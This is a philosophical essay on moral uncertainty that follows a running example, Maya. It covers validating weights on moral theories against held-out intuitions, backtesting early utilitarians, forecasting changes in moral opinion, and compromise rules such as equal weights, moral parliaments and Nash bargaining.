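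Asking more people helps a lot if their errors are independent. With 100 judges for every case, about 16 cases would be enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5. But if half of the noise variance comes from something in each case that affects all the judges alike, Maya needs about 400 cases, however many people she asks. For example, a name and a photograph in a case could sway everyone. Beckstead cites a study in which people were more willing to help one identified child than eight unidentified ones.

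Powers proposes that philosophers give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "You can harm one person to save many" generates both the original trolley case and the footbridge case. The Tractor Case seems to need an extra clause about tractors, so a model of harming one to save many might reasonably ignore it. Someone looking for exceptionless moral laws couldn't ignore it, because those laws would have to cover every case.

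This proposal partly answers the doubt about whether there are enough new cases. Powers finds that students who have just learned about Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck, can invent good ones in five minutes. If a simple rule lets students write cases that quickly, there is no shortage of cases that no theorist has seen. But judgments about cases from one rule are likely to share errors, like readings from the second compass, so Maya would need several quite different rules.

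### What a usable split would need

People who had no part in building the theories should write the test cases after the theories are final. Changing the names in a famous case isn't enough to make it new. If the cases Maya gets wrong lead her to add fairness to the list, those cases have helped to build the new combination, and she needs fresh ones to test it. Philosophers ordinarily skip this step and fit the revised principle to the case that refuted the old one.

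A held-out judgment is a weak test of the weights if Maya has fit them to another judgment much like it. She should instead leave out all her judgments in one domain, such as food, medicine or friendship, fit the weights to the rest, and repeat this for each domain.

In the earlier example, fairness was missing from both theories but had a correlation of 0.5 with welfare, which raised the best weight on the welfare theory to 0.725. If Maya holds out single acts from the same mix, the misfit with that weight is about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get with a weight of 0.6. Suppose that in one domain the acts that do the most good tend to be unfair, so the correlation is −0.5. The misfit there is about 0.34 with the fitted weight and still 0.25 with a weight of 0.6. Maya will see that the fitted weight does worse in that domain only if she holds out the whole domain.

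Beckstead's remarks on what makes a counterexample strong suggest choosing unfamiliar kinds of cases about which people still have firm opinions, rather than looking for ever stranger ones. Hänni and Popper raise the possibility that errors in judging ever stranger cases will be unrelated to errors in judging familiar ones, but they leave it open.

Beckstead's example comes from Derek Parfit. In Hell One, some people suffer terribly. Hell Two contains the same people and many more who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, implies that Hell Two is better. Some people liked the theory because quality seemed to matter more than quantity, but they had mostly been thinking about happy lives. Miserable lives were in effect a held-out domain, and the theory failed there.

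**Judges who don't know the theories.** A committed utilitarian may answer by working out what utilitarianism implies. Suppose a third of Maya's judges do this and report $x$, while the others follow $0.6x-0.4z$ on average. The fitted weight on the welfare theory rises from 0.6 to 0.73, and the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ scores +0.2 instead of −0.2. The result then depends partly on how many utilitarians she recruited.

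Laypeople are the obvious alternative. Williamson reports that, in recent well-controlled experiments, their verdicts on most thought experiments match those of professional philosophers fairly well, whatever their ethnicity or gender. This agreement eases the worry about contamination, but it also limits what new judges can add, because if everyone relies on the same mental shortcuts, laypeople will make the same mistakes as philosophers, however many of them we ask.

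Maya should choose the cases, the judges and the loss before she sees any results. If she tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, assuming the tests are independent.

Maya also needs a rule for discarding judgments, because otherwise she can blame every failed prediction on the people judging. Powers notes that advice to use only correct verdicts amounts to telling people to get better at ethics. Williamson offers a useful standard for those who think knowledge is justified true belief and want to dismiss the usual verdict on Gettier cases. They should at least name the faulty mental shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads to this verdict. Maya could discard the judgments about refugee camps on these grounds, since people make the same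 mistake with money. Beckstead mentions that they will walk a few blocks to save \$50 on a \$150 jacket but not to save \$50 on a \$2,000 cruise.

### When all the judges share a bias

Suppose Maya does all of this properly, but everyone gives too much weight to constraints. The true choiceworthiness of an act is $0.9x-0.1z$, while everybody's intuitions, including hers, follow $0.6x-0.4z$ on average. Stacking will find a weight of about 0.6 if she has enough judgments.

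| | Misfit with held-out intuitions | Misfit with the truth | Share of acts with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking (weight 0.6) | 0 | 0.18 | 15% |
| Welfare theory alone | 0.32 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Constraint theory alone | 0.72 | 1.62 | 46% |

The stacked combination predicts the held-out intuitions perfectly, apart from noise that no combination could predict. Measured against the truth, its error is nine times that of the welfare theory. The act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so Maya should now do it, but she refuses because the combination scores it at −0.2. More cases, domains and judges would make her more confident without reducing the error.

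Suspecting a bias isn't enough reason for her to go back to a single theory. If stacking on intuitions gives welfare a weight of 0.6, the result is closer to the truth than the welfare theory as long as the true weight is below 0.8. So to prefer the welfare theory, she has to think that 0.6 is too low by more than 0.2, and she needs evidence for that besides the intuitions.

Beckstead advises people who expect shared error to rely more on their prior beliefs. Suppose Maya's best guess before collecting any judgments was that the true weight is 0.9, give or take 0.2, and she thinks the shared bias could be about 0.2 in either direction. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, even unlimited judgments at 0.6 should move her estimate only halfway, to 0.75. That would cut the error from 0.18 to 0.045. But she would have done worse than plain stacking if the truth had been 0.6, and she couldn't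 tell from the held-out judgments which situation she was in.

Some biases could affect the form of the combination as well as its weights. Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* includes among its mental shortcuts adding up reasons as if they were weights on a scale, which Williamson thinks gives some wrong answers. Suppose Maya promised her friend by phone to help on Saturday and then repeated the promise by email. If she stays away, someone who adds up reasons may count two broken promises, though the email plausibly made little moral difference. A stacked combination is also additive, so it would predict this person's verdicts very well and reproduce their mistake.

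### What a good score is worth

A good held-out score is evidence that the combination will agree with similar judges about similar cases. Williamson makes a related point that an AI program trained on enough human answers to thought experiments might answer new ones much as people do, but it wouldn't show which of the human answers are true. Maya's two weights are easier to understand than such a program, but a good score wouldn't show that the judgments are true either.

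Moral realists think that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, so for them agreement with the judges is useful only so far as the judges are reliable. But if the judges are roughly right about most things, a combination of theories that predicts their judgments will be roughly right too, and it can be more reliable than any one judge because it leaves out their individual noise.

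Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts, but Hänni and Popper suggest that they could still see intuitions as evidence of a person's underlying reflective preferences. Such evidence can mislead. Maya's immediate reactions might follow a weight of 0.6 even though she would settle on 0.9 after thinking it over, so anti-realists face the same problem. Agreement with her intuitions would be enough if an act were wrong for Maya whenever it now seemed wrong to her. Her intuitions then couldn't be biased, and the two misfit columns in the table would be the same. But few people would accept this view after learning that they had preferred the smaller refugee camp for no good reason.

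Beckstead considers the objection that, if morality is about idealised preferences, people in the past may have made few errors by their own standards. He replies that they clearly did make serious errors, so a theory of morality that can't account for these errors is less plausible.

An anti-realist can narrow the gap by testing the combination on more careful judgments. Maya could judge each case on several days, varying the order of the cases and viewing the numbers for rival options side by side. This takes longer, so she will have fewer judgments, and it won't remove every bias. Beckstead cites evidence that people warned about hindsight bias and overconfidence still show both.

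Held-out judgments are most useful to someone who only wants to act consistently with their own considered judgments. If Maya can't think through every choice from scratch, she wants weights that give the answers she would have reached by doing so. She can measure how well the weights do this by testing them on her own new judgments, so she doesn't need other judges.

Even this aim is hard to apply when the judgments contradict each other. Beckstead describes a series of 200 options from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In the first, two people receive painful but non-fatal electric shocks for nine years. Each later option doubles the number of people and shortens the shocks by a tenth, so the last involves about 10⁶⁰ people and lasts a fifth of a second. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the first option seems worse than the last. No consistent ranking can match all 200 of these judgments,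 but one can match 199. Maya would score 99.5% whether she gave up the judgment about the first and last options or the judgment about one of the steps, so the score doesn't help her choose.

Judgments can also be consistent but wrong. Someone in Kant's time could have fitted weights to their considered judgments about marriage, tested the weights on new cases and got an excellent score. To find out that those judgments were wrong, they would have needed judges who didn't share their prejudice, such as people living two centuries later.

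## Later moral judgments as held-out data

People in Kant's time could have written down the weights they gave to different moral theories and left them for judges born two centuries later to score. Forecasters do much the same when they publish a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Recording the weights in advance also prevents leakage, because nobody can fit a theory to a verdict that doesn't exist yet.

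*Future-proof ethics* (Karnofsky 2022) asks how people could reliably make decisions that will look good after much more moral progress. Karnofsky expects some readers to take this to mean decisions they would approve of themselves after more thinking and learning, and others to take it to mean decisions that future generations won't find abhorrent. Maya can run the personal version of this test within a year and largely control the conditions. The historical version can take longer than a lifetime, so people who use it mostly ask which past thinkers would have passed.

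### Maya's own judgments a year later

As with her other held-out tests, Maya should decide in advance on the cases, the loss and her rule for discarding judgments. For this test, she should also write down her present judgments, the weights she wants to compare, and what will count as reflection, such as what she will read and whom she will talk to.

Weights fitted to her present judgments serve as a benchmark. They amount to a forecast that she won't change her mind, so they could score very well if she spent the year without thinking about ethics. Suppose her judgments now follow $0.6x-0.4z$, but she suspects a shared bias and has raised the weight on welfare to 0.75. A year later, her judgments follow $0.8x-0.2z$. The misfit is 0.08 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.005 for 0.75, so the adjustment brought her closer to her later view. With the same noise as before, she would need about 140 later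 judgments to tell the two weights apart.

If her judgments hadn't changed, that wouldn't show they were right. The psychologists Luttrell and Togans (2021) tested in a series of studies whether opinions last longer when people see them as moral ones. If they do, a forecast of no change will tend to score well in ethics even when the opinions are mistaken.

The forecast can also influence the outcome. Maya may remember the number and want to be consistent, or a year of breaking promises for the greater good may make it feel normal. Let $f$ be the weight she forecasts, $w^*$ the weight she would have reached without a forecast, and $k$ the share of the gap between them that the forecast closes. The measured misfit is then

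$$2(1-k)^2(f-w^*)^2$$

With $f=0.6$, $w^*=0.8$ and $k=0.5$, the misfit falls from 0.08 to 0.02, so the forecast looks much more accurate than it was. With $k=1$, every forecast comes true. A friend could fit the weights and keep them sealed until Maya has finished judging, but Maya couldn't act on them until then. As a compromise, she could use her weights among friends and leave the medical ones sealed.

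Her later view will also depend on which arguments she happens to encounter. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, ran an experiment with 375 people and nine moral issues, and measured how opinions changed after people read a short argument. Some arguments appealed to harm or fairness, and others to loyalty, authority or purity. For example, one argument against adultery was that affairs hurt the spouse, and another was that they betray a bond. The results supported the prediction that arguments from harm and fairness can sway everyone, while the others sway only conservatives.

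So Maya might end up at 0.8 after a year of reading about suffering, but at 0.5 after a year of reading about loyalty. In that case, there is no single "judgment after reflection" for her to predict. She could ask someone who disagrees with her to choose half of the reading, but she would still learn only what she thinks after one reading list.

### Bentham's record

Investors *backtest* a trading rule by working out how much it would have earned on past prices. The equivalent in ethics is to check which theory would have led someone long ago to the views most people hold now. Utilitarians do well in the usual version of this test. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the right to divorce and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. John Stuart Mill was the second member of the British parliament to call for women's suffrage, according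 to the profile *John Stuart Mill* on a website that promotes utilitarianism. Karnofsky suggests that this way of thinking has a record of being ahead of its time.

These claims are broadly accurate, although Bentham never published his defence of homosexuality. But a list of successes can't show how often the early utilitarians were right, because it leaves out their failures. Scarre's *Utilitarianism and Evil* admires their reforms but also describes views that now look wrong. The table below includes some of these, along with James Mill's argument in his *Essay on Government* that women didn't need the vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests.

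| Utilitarian | View that later opinion accepted | View that later opinion rejected |
|---|---|---|
| William Godwin | Political freedom | Killing a man because an oracle says public safety requires it |
| James Mill | Representative government in Britain | No self-government for India, no vote for women |
| John Stuart Mill | Votes for women | No self-government for India |
| James Fitzjames Stephen | | Opposition to John Stuart Mill's case for women's rights |

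A reader commenting on *Future-proof ethics* mentions Stephen, a judge, and wonders whether the best-known utilitarians are famous partly because their ideas won acceptance. Nobody has also settled which thinkers belong in the table. Scarre's list of writers who made general happiness the test of institutions includes David Hume and the clergyman William Paley. Scholars cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* find similar ideas in the medieval Indian philosopher Śāntideva.

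Luck alone could produce a reformer with a record like Bentham's. Suppose 1,000 reformers each disagree with their society on ten issues, and a coin toss settles each issue. The chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is 62%, and people would remember that reformer.

Bentham's list has about ten items, but they aren't independent tests, because someone who distrusts traditional authority would probably accept most of them. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, ten views contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. John Stuart Mill's views add less evidence than those of a thinker with no ties to Bentham would, because his father and Bentham raised him to be utilitarianism's next spokesman.

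A backtest of utilitarians also needs non-utilitarians for comparison. Mary Wollstonecraft, who was not a utilitarian, defended women's rights in 1792. Kant defended husbands' authority over their wives, but he condemned European conquests overseas in 1795. He therefore did better than both Mills on empire but worse than John Stuart Mill on women's rights.

Even a perfect record would be more direct evidence about the thinkers than about their theory. Karnofsky grants in a footnote that "utilitarians were ahead of the curve" doesn't mean that utilitarianism was. People who like the theory may just have good moral judgment, which Karnofsky would still count as a reason to listen to such people today. Failures are just as hard to attribute to the theory. Both Mills believed that the East India Company, which employed them, was improving Indian lives, so a utilitarian with a more accurate picture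 of India could have reached the opposite verdict. We can't solve this problem by working out what the theory actually implied in 1800, because we already know which answer we hope to find.

A more basic problem for Maya is that the best-known cases contain almost no information about her weights. Slavery makes people miserable and also violates nearly every constraint. An act with $x=-3$ and $z=3$ scores $-3w-3(1-w)=-3$ whatever the weight. She needs old disputes in which welfare and constraints conflicted and opinion has since settled. I suspect there are few of these, because disputes of that kind usually don't settle.

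### Forecasting shifts in moral opinion

Moral opinion may not change at random. *Moral argument theory*, developed by researchers in Sweden, builds on the asymmetry that Jansson and Strimling tested. It predicts that an opinion will gradually spread if it has an *argument advantage*, meaning that it is easier to defend than the opposing one with the widely accepted arguments (those from harm, fairness and liberty).

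*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes one way to measure the advantage. Participants say which of four kinds of argument (harm, violence, fairness and liberty) support each side of an issue. If two of the four support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Liberals and conservatives give very similar answers, with a correlation of 0.92 across 27 issues.

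The theory's mathematical model is simplest when everyone is a liberal. Let $l$ be the share of people who hold the advantaged opinion and $a$ the size of its advantage. In each period, a person has a probability $d$ of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If the two disagree, the argument succeeds with probability $s$ when it favours the advantaged side and $(1-a)s$ when it favours the other. The change in the share is then

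$$ds\,l(1-l)-(1-a)\,ds\,l(1-l)=a\,ds\,l(1-l)$$

This gives an S-shaped curve, with the log odds of holding the opinion rising at a nearly constant rate proportional to $a$. In a mixed population, conservatives follow more slowly, because they sometimes hear arguments from liberals.

In 2019 Pontus Strimling and others compared argument advantages with 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. According to Jansson and Strimling, the advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity explained little. But this was a backtest. People rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, and may have found it easier to think of good arguments for the winning side.

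A forecast made in advance avoids this problem. For *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, researchers published predictions for 102 opinions before the next results of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, came out. The pandemic delayed the survey to 2021, and it covered 60 of these opinions. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points.

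| Forecast | Error, all 60 opinions | Direction right | Error, 46 opinions | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 5.4 | 68% | 4.0 | 76% |
| Past trend continues | 5.4 | 60% | 4.3 | 61% |
| No change | 5.7 | | 4.6 | |

The 46 leave out opinions about police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for supporters of military rule. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had probably shifted these opinions suddenly. The researchers hadn't planned this exclusion, so the results for all 60 are the better test. Across all 60, the argument-based forecast clearly beat a forecast of no change, but only by about 0.3 points. The survey had also moved online, and its response rate had dropped from 60% to 17%. The gap is wider over longer periods. In a retrospective forecast of 2018 from data up to 2010, the errors were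 4.5 points using argument advantages and 6.7 points assuming no change.

Later work has mostly supported the theory. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends for 35 policies. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. In the analyses they planned in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen from another. Some of the 33 issues overlap, since three are about abortion and two about homosexuality.

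The one badly wrong prediction concerned equal rights for immigrants, which had one of the largest argument advantages, yet support for them seems to have fallen. This is probably a bigger problem for the expectation that moral concern will keep widening than the correlations suggest.

Polls cover only a few decades. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) went further back in *ProgressGym* by training language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wrote 5,104 questions and used each model's answers to build a moral profile with 19 dimensions. In one task, a program must use the changes in values from century to century to produce a model whose profile resembles those of later centuries, with more credit for resembling centuries further ahead.

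This is close to what Maya would want from history, but nine centuries provide only eight steps. All the historical models also began as versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model may contain traces of what came later. The task scores closeness to later values as progress, so a century in which morality got worse would also count as progress.

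### Better or only later

An accurate forecast of future opinion gives Maya a reason to change her weights only if future opinion is likely to be better than hers. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagines that an immortal totalitarian regime is about to take over the world, in which case we could future-proof our ethics by adopting its beliefs. Another imagines future parents who raise several babies for three months, keep the one they like best, and painlessly kill the rest.

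Moral opinion can also seem to be converging on our present views even if it has no direction. *Whither Moral Progress?* raises this worry about charts of the difference between past and present. If opinion drifts at random with a variance of $\sigma^2$ per year, the expected squared distance between today's opinion and that of $t$ years ago is $\sigma^2t$. This distance shrinks steadily to zero as $t$ does, so pure drift looks like steady movement towards our views.

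Sceptics conclude that people whose moral views prevailed are judging those views by their own standards. We call Bentham ahead of his time because he agreed with us, and someone from 1400 who applied the same test would see centuries of decline. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, replies that "progress" means only changes the reader considers improvements, for instance because they come from better knowledge or reasoning. That rules out the totalitarian regime. But if Maya decides which later changes count, her present views partly determine the result of the test meant to check them.

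A better reply from moral realists is that agreement among people who reach it under good conditions is evidence, much as agreement between separate measurements is. There is some agreement to explain. Strimling and colleagues divided their societies into two random halves 300 times, and the patterns of moral change in the two halves always correlated at 0.57 or higher, which independent random drift wouldn't produce.

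Shared error could explain the pattern, however, because countries trade ideas and may copy each other's mistakes. Moral argument theory also explains it without assuming any moral truth, since arguments from harm and liberty spread because more people accept them. Bentham relied on such arguments, so his views had a good chance of spreading whether or not they were right. A realist can answer that more people accept arguments from harm because harm really matters, and the polls fit both accounts equally well.

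How much to trust a later moral opinion depends partly on how it won. Many people once believed they had duties to ghosts, and as one commenter points out, we dropped those duties after learning more about the world. That gives us much more reason to trust the later view than if it had spread through conquest or censorship. Maya could decide in advance to count only later judgments from groups that know the relevant facts, can argue freely, and include the people the act affects. She would still need a moral view about who counts as affected.

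For slavery, that last condition probably mattered most. Enslaved people presumably already knew that their enslavement was wrong. Someone in 1780 who wanted judges without the slaveholders' prejudice could have asked them, instead of waiting a hundred years. Maya can likewise ask the people who would be harmed by the acts she is judging, while allowing for some bias in their own favour, but Harry can't do the same with the pig.

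## Choosing when no validation data can be trusted

Even if Maya distrusts every judgment she could fit weights to, whether her own, other people's, or those of people not yet born, she still has to decide what to do on Saturday. We can compare the rules she has left by adding a third option to her choice and inventing new scores. She can spend all day at the food bank, move her friend's heavy furniture and then go to the food bank, or help her friend all day as she promised.

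| | Welfare theory | Constraint theory |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank | 10 | −9 |
| Split day | 6.5 | −5 |
| Keep the promise | 0 | 0 |

Her credences are still 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in the constraint theory, although she thinks both are false and can't say exactly what those numbers mean. Under MEC, the food bank scores 2.4, the split day 1.9 and keeping the promise 0, so she would go to the food bank.

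### Equal weights

Forecasters who don't trust their weights can weight every model equally. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that this simple average often beats more sophisticated weights in simulations and large forecasting competitions. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. It is a puzzle because equal weights are always one of the possible choices, so the best weights can't do worse than them.

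The usual explanation is that the best weights are unknown and have to be estimated. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame errors in those estimates. If the best weights are close to equal, estimating them gains almost nothing and adds noise. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that estimated weights can also bias the combination, even if every forecast in it is unbiased.

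Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute part of the puzzle to how forecasters compare the methods. In one simulation the best weight was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations the standard test failed more than half the time to detect that equal weights were worse. They recommend estimating the weights and the models' parameters together, though this did worse than stacking in Yao and colleagues' small samples. Maya's theories have no parameters to estimate, so this remedy wouldn't help her.

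Equal weights aren't always best. They did worse than most other combinations in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which includes forecasts of the first hard freeze of the season. *The Simulacrum* (2026) compares a neural network's learned combination of two forecasting methods with their plain average. The learned combination did better in about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

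In Maya's earlier example, stacking beat equal weights only after about 50 judgments, because errors in a weight fitted to $n$ judgments add about $1/n$ to the misfit. If the right weight on the welfare theory is $w^*$, the break-even point is roughly

$$n=\frac{1}{2(w^*-0.5)^2}$$

Those judgments have to be largely free of shared bias. If a shared bias shifts the fitted weight by $b$, the misfit of stacking with $n$ judgments is $2b^2+1/n$. With $w^*=0.6$ and a bias of 0.05, Maya needs about 67 judgments instead of 50. With a bias of 0.1, no number of judgments is enough.

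| Right weight | Misfit of equal weights | Judgments needed without bias | Bias at which stacking never wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 13 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | a handful | 0.4 |

Equal weights also limit how wrong Maya can be if she has no idea what the right weight is. If the truth is some mixture of her two theories, the misfit of equal weights can't exceed 0.5, whereas following a single theory could produce a misfit of 2.

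This doesn't require either theory to be correct, but the result depends on the units and on how the theories are listed. Rival inflation forecasts all come in percentage points, whereas "equal weights" has no definite meaning for Maya until she decides how many units of welfare equal one unit of constraint violation. If she lists the welfare theory five times, it gets five times the weight of a theory listed once. With the units in the table, the food bank scores 0.5, splitting the day 0.75 and keeping the promise 0, so she would split the day.

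### Penalising options that depend on the model being right

Economists have a more cautious rule for people who know that their models are simplifications. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, begin with a set $Q$ of "structured" models, which have some scientific reasoning behind them, as climate models do. The decision-maker fears that none of these is correct, and so also considers every other probability distribution $p$, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest structured model. In the most tractable version, the value of an option $f$ is

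$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Bigl\{E_p[u(f)]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}D(p\,\|\,q)\Bigr\}$$

where $u$ is the utility of an outcome and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low $\lambda$ means a strong fear of misspecification, because it makes distant distributions cheap to consider.

Suppose Maya can either drive the food bank's refrigerated van or pack boxes. Her only model gives the delivery a 90% chance of going well, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance of spoiled food, which is worth −20. Packing boxes is worth 6 for certain. Driving has the higher expected value, 7. But with $\lambda=20$ its value falls to 4.0, which comes from a distribution with a 33% chance of spoiled food. The value of packing stays at 6 because it doesn't depend on the probabilities, so she packs boxes.

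That is sensible advice about vans, but the criterion is harder to apply to moral uncertainty. It uses one utility function and varies only the probabilities, while Maya's doubts are about the utility function itself.

One way to adapt it is to treat the two theories as possible states of the world, with her credences as the model she distrusts. The criterion then becomes

$$V(A)=-\lambda\log\sum_i C(T_i)\,e^{-CW_i(A)/\lambda}$$

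| $\lambda$ | Food bank | Split day | Keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (MEC) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −4.6 | −1.1 | 0 |

Maya goes to the food bank if $\lambda$ is above about 56, splits the day if it is between about 8.5 and 56, and keeps her promise if it is below about 8.5. She has no ethical basis for choosing a value. This version also guards against the wrong error, because it protects her if her credence of 0.6 should have been 0.4 but still requires one of her two theories to be correct. The divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a theory with a credence of 0, so the minimum never includes a theory missing from her list.

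The other way is to vary the values. Suppose each option's score may be off by some amount $\delta$, with a penalty of $\delta^2/2\kappa$. The worst case then lowers every score by $\kappa/2$, so the ranking never changes.

To get a different ranking, Maya has to say which errors are plausible. If the coefficients in $0.6x-0.4z$ may be wrong, with the same kind of penalty on each, the cautious score is

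$$0.6x-0.4z-\frac{\kappa}{2}(x^2+z^2)$$

This no longer relies on either theory being correct, and it penalises acts that do a lot of good or harm. But the result depends on where she sets the zero point. If she measures $x$ and $z$ from keeping the promise, as in the table, she keeps it when $\kappa$ is large enough. If she measures them from a day at the food bank, she chooses the food bank for every $\kappa$. So the rule mostly favours whatever she already regards as doing nothing. The rule also applies no penalty for considerations she has never measured, such as fairness.

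### Several exchange rates

Zanetti suggests guarding against model risk by choosing an option that does well enough under several exchange rates between the theories. One way to set the rates is to give every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Another is variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance. An option that wins only because of a huge score on one improbable theory tends to do well under some of these rates and badly under others, so a cautious person would discard it.

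For Maya, the first row below uses the scores as given. The second gives the theories equal distances between best and worst, and the third gives them equal spreads across Saturday's options. The fourth equalises the spreads over a whole year of choices. In this example, promises rarely come up, so the constraint theory's scores vary half as much over the year as the welfare theory's, and each of its units therefore counts double.

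| Normalisation | Food bank | Split day | Keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Same best and worst | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Same spread, Saturday's options | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Same spread, a year's choices | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

With only the first three, the food bank always wins. The fourth makes it the worst option, while the split day is close to the best in every row. Zanetti's advice then favours the split day, even though it never comes first.

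This is a sound way to check whether a verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. But Maya's answer depends on whether she thinks of the fourth normalisation, so her list of normalisations, like her list of theories, may be missing something important. The sums also still use her credences, and changing the normalisation doesn't correct for a missing theory.

### Parliaments and bargains

Another approach is to look for a compromise instead of an average. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, take up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

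The deception, which real members of parliament would soon notice, gives even the majority a reason to offer concessions. If the delegates knew that the majority would win, instead of expecting a lottery, 60 of them could ignore the other 40.

On Saturday, 60 of Maya's delegates represent the welfare theory and 40 the constraint theory. Without a deal, they expect a 60% chance of the food bank and a 40% chance of keeping the promise, which is worth 6 on the welfare theory and −5.4 on the constraint theory. The split day is worth more on both theories, 6.5 and −5 respectively, so all the delegates vote for it.

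In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts the welfare of vertebrates, 0.1 in one that counts the welfare of all animals, and 0.2 in one that forbids eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the pie. The linguine is the most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.5. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but is not strongly opposed by any. They concede that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

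Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, prefer a marketplace to a parliament as a model for handling moral uncertainty. In their main case, Jane wants to give away her fortune and divides her credence between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences.

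MEC rarely supports this. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, and each theory rates a dollar to its preferred cause five times as highly as a dollar to the other. If $d$ is the percentage that goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

$$0.6(100+4d)+0.4(500-4d)=260+0.8d$$

This rises with every dollar moved to deworming, so the soup kitchens get nothing.

In the marketplace, each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in it. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a contract if both gain from it. In the soup-kitchen case, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the money stays split. In another case, the representatives have equal shares, and one would fund fertility treatment while the other would fund contraception, so their gifts would cancel out. Both think malaria nets are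 better than nothing, so they agree to buy those instead.

To decide which contract the representatives reach, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution. If $d$ is now what happens without a deal, the solution is the option $a$ that maximises

$$\bigl[CW_1(a)-CW_1(d)\bigr]\times\bigl[CW_2(a)-CW_2(d)\bigr]$$

among the options that both sides prefer to $d$. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and changes nothing, so nobody has to compare units across theories, and a theory can't dominate by assigning enormous stakes.

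When the options can't be divided, each representative gets a chance to decide instead of a share of the money. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can save either group, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You have equal credence in a view on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe and one on which it counts a quarter as much. A coin toss between the two rescues is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, while doing nothing is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to do nothing. MEC would recommend saving the canaries, which has an expected value of 12.5, compared with 12 for doing nothing.

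The split day is the bargaining solution for Maya, with a product of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Newberry and Ord argue that MEC seldom recommends compromises, and her case supports this. MEC favours the split day only if her credence in the welfare theory is between about 0.43 and 0.53. If the bargainers can also agree to draw lots between options, the split day is the most likely outcome for any credence between about 0.30 and 0.80.

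Bargaining therefore makes Maya's choice less sensitive to her credences, but it still uses them. A theory gets 60 delegates, or 60% of the money, because she has a credence of 0.6 that it is correct. If she thinks both theories are false, she has no more reason to give them 60 and 40 delegates than to use 0.6 and 0.4 in a weighted sum. She could treat the shares as a fair division of influence, which doesn't require either theory to be correct, but then she needs a reason why the division is fair. Bargaining also gives no influence to theories nobody has thought of.

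### Bargains that fall apart across choices

Bargaining also violates *independence*, a standard axiom of rational choice. The axiom says that if one option is better than another, a coin toss between the better option and some third option should be better than a coin toss between the worse option and that same third option. Suppose that, compared with having no deal, L gains 4 on each of two theories, M gains 10 on the first and 1 on the second, and N gains 0 and 10. The Nash product, which multiplies the two gains, is 16 for L and 10 for M, so L is better. But a coin toss between L and N has expected gains of 2 and 7, with a product of 14, while a coin toss between M and N has expected gains of 5 and 5.5, with a product of 27.5, so the toss with M is better.

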